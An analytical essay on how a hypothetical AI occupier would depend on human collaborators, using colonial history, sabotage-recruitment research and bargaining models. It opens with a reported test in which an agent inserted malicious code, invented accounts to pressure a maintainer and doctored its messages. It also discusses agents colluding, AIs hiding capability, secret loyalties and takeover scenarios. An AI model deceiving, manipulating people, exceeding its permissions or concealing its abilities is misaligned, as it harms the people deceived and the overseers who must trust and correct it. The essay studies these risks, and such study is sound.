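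In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into real, publicly used software. Volunteer maintainers decide what goes into such software. The agent looked up who they were, created accounts for several invented people, and used them to press a maintainer, who refused to accept the code. When someone challenged the agent in public, it edited its earlier messages to look innocent and considered starting again under another name.

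Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, but AISI gives several reasons for caution. The agents were pursuing a goal people had set, some instructions wrongly implied that the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had forbidden them to approach outsiders. It was also unclear what the agent believed. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, it reasoned that the website was probably real but seems to have thought the developers were part of the test.

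AISI reported mixed evidence about what the agent believed. It had seen only a few such actions, under very specific conditions, and could not yet say how likely they would be elsewhere.

Even so, the incident is the clearest evidence so far that an AI can manipulate strangers on its own initiative to achieve a goal. It is weaker evidence about recruitment, because the agent sought one person's approval once and failed to get it. The invented supporters matter more for an AI occupier. Colonial governments had to find a real chief to testify that their subjects were content, whereas an AI can invent a crowd of contented people for almost nothing. But invented supporters can't do physical work such as repairing power lines, and people who learn that they are fake may trust the next real supporter less.

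The agents in the same test also helped one another. One left public messages offering to cooperate with other agents and passed on accounts that later agents found and used. An AI occupier could likewise use copies of itself or other AI systems in many of the posts that human occupiers needed collaborators to fill, as long as the work was on a computer.

### Attachment

Some people have taken an AI's side without being paid or deceived. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, a model that many ChatGPT users found unusually warm, with GPT-5. Some users protested that they had lost a friend or a partner, others a tool they worked well with. Within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. When the company announced that it would withdraw the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, users petitioned and campaigned again. OpenAI said that only about 0.1 per cent of its users still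 chose GPT-4o each day, which would have been several hundred thousand people.

These users knew that GPT-4o was an AI, and their first campaign changed a large company's decision. But they were defending something they enjoyed, and signing a petition takes much less commitment than guarding a data centre against one's neighbours. No public evidence shows that the model planned or directed the campaign. Much of its appeal came from agreeing with people, and a model that began giving them orders might lose that appeal.

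Even so, one in a thousand of a billion users is a million people, far more than the thousands of directed workers that Cotra thinks might one day be enough and far fewer than Lee's tens of millions. Few of them would know how to repair an electrical transformer. The second campaign failed, and OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT that February as planned.

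## Would reliance on people expose an AI occupier in the same way?

Insurgents gain by attacking an occupier's recruits when several conditions hold at once. The occupier needs local people to tell it who its enemies are, and has too few people of its own to hold the territory. It can't see most of what its recruits do, while the insurgents can find the recruits and hurt or shame them. The recruits doubt that the occupier will protect them for as long as they need it. An AI occupier that still needed people to repair its power lines would probably meet some of these conditions but not others. No AI has held power this way, so any claim about what one would do is an inference from human occupiers, from models or from how today's AI systems behave.

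### Conquerors with few soldiers

Little published work makes the comparison directly. The AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) proposed three conquerors of the early 1500s as precedents for an AI takeover. Hernán Cortés in Mexico, Francisco Pizarro in Peru and Afonso de Albuquerque, who seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, each fought far richer and more populous states with about a thousand Europeans or fewer. All three exploited local quarrels to win allies, and native allies made up 98 per cent of Cortés's army. In a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo described conquest as a diplomatic process in which the newcomer persuades people to obey by looking like a better bet than rival rulers, and each victory brings allies for the next battle.

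If this is right, an AI could take power with human help long before it had overwhelming weapons. But three cases chosen because they succeeded are weak evidence about the odds. When someone asked about conquistadors who failed, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen expeditions had wandered around the Americas, found little and starved.

The comparison also covers little beyond the takeover. In the discussion, one participant suspected that for about a generation a newly conquered region costs more to hold than it brings in. Another replied that the Spanish had left local rulers in place, taken over their systems of tribute and forced labour, and favoured the Tlaxcala, who had fought on their side. Spain therefore still needed local people long after it had won, yet it kept Mexico for three centuries. An occupier can depend on local people and still keep control as long as they fear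 each other more than they fear the occupier, or have nobody better to turn to.

### Information

Small Wars Journal's short story *The Sun is Setting* (2025) imagines an occupier in 2084 that has no soldiers and rules through the personal data that reaches everyone. An AI occupier would differ most from a human one in how it handles information.

In the earlier example of a town of 100,000 people with 500 insurgents, local informers produced a list of suspects that was 38 per cent insurgents. Suppose an AI that reads phones, cameras and payments also finds 60 per cent of the insurgents but wrongly flags only one in a thousand other residents. The other rows change one assumption at a time.

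| Who flags suspects | Insurgents in town | Insurgents flagged | Others flagged | Insurgents among those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informers (0.5% false flags) | 500 | 300 | 498 | 38% |
| AI surveillance (0.1% false flags) | 500 | 300 | 100 | 75% |
| The same, but insurgents hide well | 500 | 50 | 100 | 33% |
| The same, but insurgents are rare | 50 | 30 | 100 | 23% |

At 75 per cent, the AI would do about twice as well as the informers, and it would not name people out of personal grudges. Informers may therefore be the first recruits an AI occupier could do without. Insurgents would then lose much of their usual advantage, because they need only silence from most people, and that silence would protect them less if the occupier could identify them without asking anyone.

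The assumed false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent is demanding because it has to hold for the whole period of surveillance. If the AI rechecked everyone every day and each check were an independent draw, it would wrongly flag 31 per cent of the innocent residents within a year. In practice, errors would fall repeatedly on the same people, such as those too poor to own a phone, who would look exactly like insurgents who had left theirs at home. The last two rows also show that most of the people the AI flagged would be innocent if insurgents were careful or few. Informers would do much worse in a town with only 50 insurgents, where about 6 per cent of the people they named would be insurgents. The AI would probably keep some informers to report what people say out of range of microphones.

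Killing the remaining informers would achieve less than it did in the Mekong Delta, where the Viet Cong cut off much of Saigon's information this way. Insurgents would have more reason to attack cameras, cables and phone masts, which someone would then have to repair.

### From guards to technicians

By the U.S. Army's usual ratio, a territory of ten million people needs at least 200,000 soldiers and police. An AI could replace many of them with machines, probably sooner than it could replace electricians, because watching a gate takes only a camera and an alarm, while repairing a transformer takes dexterity. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group could use AI to seize a state, expects that drones and robots will eventually be able to replace soldiers entirely, though it acknowledges that militaries will be cautious about this.

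The recruits who remain would then be mostly technicians, drivers and miners. Their neighbours would see them differently from a milicien or a harki. The boycott of the Irish police caused the boycotters little hardship, since most could manage without a constable. Few people can shun the woman who keeps the hospital's power on, and an insurgent who shot her would have to justify the blackout to the people whose support he needed.

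Being needed can also give people influence. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued this in 2025 in describing what they call gradual disempowerment. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises their argument that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human labour and thought, and that automation removes this reason. People could lose influence this way without anyone taking power by force. If this is right, people under an AI occupier would keep some say over how it treated them while it needed them.

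History supports only a weaker version of the claim that relying on people gives them leverage over an occupier. Germany badly needed the 600,000 French workers who went to its factories, but they had almost no say in anything. Workers have leverage only if they can refuse and their employer can't easily replace them.

Mohseni's game-theoretic model separates these conditions. Let $\theta$ be the share of its output that an AI would keep if people stopped cooperating, and $\gamma$ the share that people could cost it in a conflict. Let $x_h$ be the share of all resources that people need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that cares nothing for people will agree to leave them that much only if

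$$x_h < (1-\theta) + \gamma$$

Suppose the AI would keep 40 per cent of its output without people, and they could destroy another 10 per cent. It might then concede up to 70 per cent of resources. If better robots raised $\theta$ to 95 per cent and better defences cut $\gamma$ to 1 per cent, it would concede at most 6 per cent. That might still be enough, because in the model people would need only 5 per cent to live as well as before if AI made resources twenty times as productive in human hands. But the inequality gives only the most the AI would concede. An AI with a strong bargaining position would concede only what keeps people working, which may be much less.

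Mohseni also shows that if the AI can buy the same work from any of several groups, each group gets only what it would have had without a deal, however much the AI depends on the work. A lineman whom the AI could replace tomorrow with a stranger taking instructions through an earpiece has little leverage, even if the AI would collapse without linemen. If several AIs competed for the same workers, the workers' pay would rise, but never above what their work is worth to the AIs.

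### Watching the recruits

An AI that filmed its recruits all day would catch far more cheating than a human occupier could. If a camera caught the militia leader 95 per cent of the time, his expected loss from collecting the 1,000-dollar toll would rise from 800 dollars a month to 3,800. Extortion, invented names on the payroll and sheikhs taking a cut would all become much harder.

Watching workers doesn't help an employer who can't risk punishing them, and the AI would depend most on the workers whose skills it could not copy. Watching may also miss their bad work, because without good sensors for what a skilled hand feels, the AI would struggle to tell whether a worker had tightened a bolt properly or only appeared to. A resentful mechanic could do slightly bad work for years, and the failures would look like ordinary wear.

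Insider attacks, though frightening, would involve a small share of the workforce. In 2012, the worst year, about one Afghan soldier or policeman in 8,000 attacked coalition troops. At the same rate, an AI with 30 million workers would face about 3,750 attackers a year, and one with 5,000 would usually face none. The rate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten for electricians, who have no rifles and no training in killing. An AI also has no trainers to shoot, so attackers would target equipment, and the AI could keep back-ups for the equipment it most needed. Close surveillance would help here too, without putting guards at risk.

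### Recruits whom nobody can find

Insurgents punish recruits they can identify. Members of Vichy's Milice lived at home, among neighbours who knew them. Neighbours have much less to notice when an employer hires by phone and never appears. Russia has recruited saboteurs in Europe this way.

*More of the Same. Russia's Crime-Terror Nexus* (2026), from ICCT, a counter-terrorism research centre in The Hague, counts 172 perpetrators and 151 incidents between February 2022 and February 2026. The incidents include arson at warehouses, bombs in parcels and an explosion on a Polish railway line. About 95 per cent of the perpetrators were ordinary citizens with no formal link to Russian intelligence, and nearly all did it for money. Recruiters often began with a simple task for a small sum, then offered bigger tasks for more money. Around half did not live in the country they attacked. They travelled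 in, carried out the attack and left, most of them for a few hundred euros.

Hiring people for sabotage takes little vetting and often little money. RUSI's *Responding to Russian Sabotage Financing*, a paper from a London defence institute based on a workshop in November 2025, reports that researchers who posed as recruits on the messaging app Telegram only had to send a copy of a passport or a few personal details to be offered a list of tasks. Payments ranged from a few dollars for graffiti to 400 dollars for installing a camera and as much as 10,000 for murder. Recruits often received less than promised. An 18-year-old who set fire to an IKEA store in Vilnius got a used car instead of 10,000 euros.

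Many of the younger recruits did not know who their real client was. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Intelligence Recruits Refugees and Migrants in NATO Countries for Espionage*, Russia gave them no help when police arrested them. A person who doesn't know he is a collaborator can't fear punishment for it, and his neighbours can't denounce him. In the participation condition, the insurgents' punishment $P$ and the social cost $S$ are close to zero for him.

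These networks were more visible than this suggests. About 90 per cent of the perpetrators ICCT studied acted with at least one other person, and anyone who knows about a crime can talk. *Russia’s low-level agents* (Schuurman 2026), a study of 145 such agents, found that Russia had used more than a third of them more than once, and over a quarter in several countries. Their handlers compartmentalised the networks so that Moscow could deny involvement, but were so careless about security that the denials did not work. RUSI reports that one broker paid three saboteurs from the same digital wallet, which let analysts trace the payments to a common source.

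An AI employer might avoid such mistakes by using a new wallet and a new invented client for every task. It might also be careless, as the agents in the British test were when they left public messages for one another. The records mostly describe people the police caught, which skews them toward saboteurs who worked in groups, because groups are easier to catch. In 2025 German authorities recorded 320 suspected sabotage attempts and rarely identified anyone.

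Germany has cameras and phone records, yet in those 320 cases its police struggled to find strangers who did one job and left. German law restricts what the police may collect, and an AI occupier would ignore such limits. Insurgents could still copy the method by paying outsiders for single attacks on the AI's equipment, which would leave the occupier no local network to uncover.

Remote hiring would help an AI occupier most with odd jobs, such as photographing a site or intimidating an opponent. Workers it needed for years, such as substation staff, would be easy for a resistance to find because they would go to the same place every morning.

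### Promises from a ruler that stays

The harkis fought for France, which could withdraw from Algeria. An AI occupier would have no home country to withdraw to and no voters tired of the war, so its recruits would have less reason to fear being left among the enemies they had fought. This would be a large advantage over France in Algeria or the United States in Iraq.

The promise could also fail because an occupier protects a recruit while it gains more than it loses by doing so, and an AI would stop gaining once machines could do the recruit's work. A technician could foresee this. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) includes a scenario in which two AI systems announce that they are the new government. More than a few per cent of people, but fewer than half, side with them, including the employees of the company that built their robots. The AIs' side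 wins a world war, and its human supporters live pleasantly for a time. Once the economy no longer needs people, the AIs kill them for raw materials. The scenario illustrates this incentive but is not evidence that an AI would act on it.

Protecting its former helpers might also take so little of a rich AI's resources that it would keep its word. Mohseni discusses the writer Matthew Barnett's argument that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them, and agrees that this holds if the AI can get everything it wants without taking what they have. But people live on land and use energy, and an AI with open-ended goals could use both. An AI that cared nothing for people would lose more than it gained by leaving them even a small share, though one that cared a little might find it worthwhile. A retired technician's safety would then depend mostly on what the AI valued, and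 her years of service would tell her very little about that.

Collaborators would also have reason to switch sides earlier under an AI occupier. Harkis deserted in large numbers only in early 1962, when France was leaving and they wanted to make peace with the next ruler. An AI occupier would be getting stronger as it stopped needing its technicians, and they could expect no next ruler. A technician would therefore gain the most by switching sides early, while her work still mattered.

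In a two-period version of Mohseni's model, people can halt the transition to a more independent AI after the first period, and they do so if they expect worse terms later. Halting can leave both sides worse off than a deal both could trust. This gives the AI a reason to make a binding promise, but nobody may be able to hold a much stronger AI to it. Mohseni concludes that any such commitment should be made early, while people still have leverage. Under an occupation it may already be too late, because the occupier controls the courts and police that would enforce the promise.

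The AI might also hide how close it was to managing without people. Mohseni shows that if people would halt a highly capable AI once they recognised it, such an AI gains by appearing weaker, whatever its aims, unless the disadvantages of hiding are too great or evaluators are likely to catch it. An occupier could likewise conceal how many robots it had, so its collaborators might not get the kind of public warning the harkis got in 1959, when de Gaulle offered Algerians self-determination.

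Foreseeing abandonment may not stop people from collaborating, however. The FLN warned harkis that France would abandon them, but men who needed money for food still enlisted. An AI that controlled the food supply could use the same pressure.

### Three situations

An AI occupier's exposure would depend heavily on how many people it needed and who gave the orders. The table gives rough judgements of how the participation condition applies in three cases.

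| | Tens of millions of dispersed workers | A few thousand guarded workers | A human faction ruling with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage ($w$) | Ordinary pay, with food and power | As high as the AI likes | A share of power |
| Penalty for refusing ($R$) | High for one person, lower if many refuse | High | Loss of position or arrest |
| Danger from insurgents ($P$) | Tiny per person | Low, except for relatives outside | High for known leaders |
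| Social cost ($S$) | Low, since neighbours need the work | Low once families move in | High |

If an AI needed tens of millions of people, as Timothy B. Lee expects, insurgents could not scare off enough of them by killing workers. If it needed 30 million, insurgents would have to kill about 226,000 a year to make the job as dangerous as serving in the Sons of Iraq was in 2008. On the assumptions used for Iraq, that danger would offset only a tenth of a $300 monthly wage. The insurgents would also have to kill many of the people who supplied their own electricity.

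Mass refusal is a more serious threat. Suppose that workers earn 300 dollars a month and that anyone who breaks a large strike would lose friends and reputation worth 500 dollars to them. A worker then stays on strike unless the expected penalty is more than the 200-dollar difference. Suppose also that the AI can jail 10,000 strikers a month, and that each would count this as a loss of 10,000 dollars. If only 10,000 people strike, all of them can expect jail, so they go back to work. The strike holds if more than 500,000 join, a threshold of under 2 per cent of the workforce, because the chance of jail is then under one in fifty and the expected penalty is below 200 dollars.

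The hard part of a strike is getting the first half a million people to stop work together when the occupier reads their messages. Machines could also make large numbers less of a protection for strikers. An AI able to jail 600,000 strikers a month could deter a strike even if all 30 million workers joined. It could also freeze everyone's bank account without needing jails, but that would starve the people whose work it needed.

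An AI occupier would be less exposed if it needed only a few thousand people, which Ajeya Cotra thinks may one day be possible. It could move them and their families behind walls and make them rich. Paying 5,000 workers a million dollars each would cost five billion dollars a year, while paying 30 million people that much would take about a quarter of the world's output. Insurgents would then struggle to reach the recruits, but might target relatives who had stayed outside.

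These workers would have real power only if the AI could not replace them. In one of Mohseni's computed examples, a small group that jointly controls something the AI needs stays better off than it was before AI until the AI is nearly independent of people, even if the AI cares nothing for the group. Everyone else needs the AI's goodwill much earlier. Engineers who alone knew how to run a chip plant might bargain like this, if the AI let them talk to one another, but they would have no obligation to ask for anything for people outside the plant. Cotra's unskilled workers with earpieces would have far less power, because billions of people could take their place.

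In the third situation, people rule and the AI works for them. Most rulers have depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse orders. Some Paris policemen warned of the July 1942 round-up, and two years later the force rose against the Germans. Forethought argues that AI systems loyal to one person could replace soldiers, police and civil servants, and so remove this check. Strikes might also lose their effect once machines could do the strikers' work, and a state with cheap AI labour could afford to watch far more of its opponents.

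A ruling faction still has weaknesses that an AI lacks. Its members have names and families, and their neighbours may know them. Its leader also cannot credibly promise to keep his allies, since, as Forethought points out, he could replace even the closest of them with AI. A minister who foresaw this would want to move against the leader before the AI systems were ready, and the leader would expect him to.

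The AI might not be loyal to the leader either. Forethought warns that someone, such as the head of the company that made it, could build secret loyalties into it. Forethought also considers a coup by people whose AI only pretends to share their goals. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power for itself. The plotters would then have been collaborators, in the sense of being its unwitting proxies. They would also have removed the soldiers who might have refused to help.

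### Refusal, strikes and violence

Insurgents who attacked an AI's power supply would also harm everyone else who used it. A French resister who blew up a railway line could hope to delay German trains more than French ones. An AI that ran the grid, however, could choose who lost power, and would presumably keep its data centres running and cut off the hospitals. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares deeply embedded AI to the power grid, which nobody can switch off without immense harm, and predicts that people will lose the skills they would need to take over again.

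Strikes by grid workers would do much of the same harm as killing technicians. But strikers can spare hospitals if they keep control of what they repair, and they can call the strike off. Killing technicians removes skills that people would need after the occupier had gone, and gives the survivors a reason to want its protection. Refusing to work looks better than killing on almost every count, except that it requires many people to act together, whereas a few can carry out an attack. None of this justifies violence against people who build or use AI today, who are not serving an occupier.

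Both methods would also give the AI a reason to automate faster. Britain replaced the constables it lost during the Irish boycott with outsiders who did not need the villagers' goodwill, and an AI would use robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about 18 dollars an hour to run and that mass production could bring the cost below one dollar. A worker paid 300 dollars for a 160-hour month costs about 1.90 dollars an hour. If an hour of robot work replaced an hour of human work, the AI would switch to robots once they cost less than that.

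If strikes and sabotage cost the AI occupier another $1,000 per worker each month, it would switch to robots once they cost about $8.10 an hour. If robot costs halved every year, the switch would come after a little over one year instead of a little over three.

This assumes that the AI cares only about cost. An occupier worried about its safety would already be building robots as fast as its factories allowed, and trouble among its electricians would hardly speed it up. Its pace would then be limited by the labour of the people who build the robots. A strike by these workers would delay the point at which the AI no longer needed people, while a strike elsewhere might bring it closer. The robot builders would also be among the first people the AI tried to replace, and probably among those it watched most closely.

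How long any strike could last depends on what people can still do for themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) note in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that disabling an AI that runs critical infrastructure would disrupt the people who rely on it, and that fallback systems and retained human skills would reduce the disruption. A town with manual controls for its waterworks, and a few people who remembered how to use them, could refuse to work for much longer than a town that had got rid of those controls.
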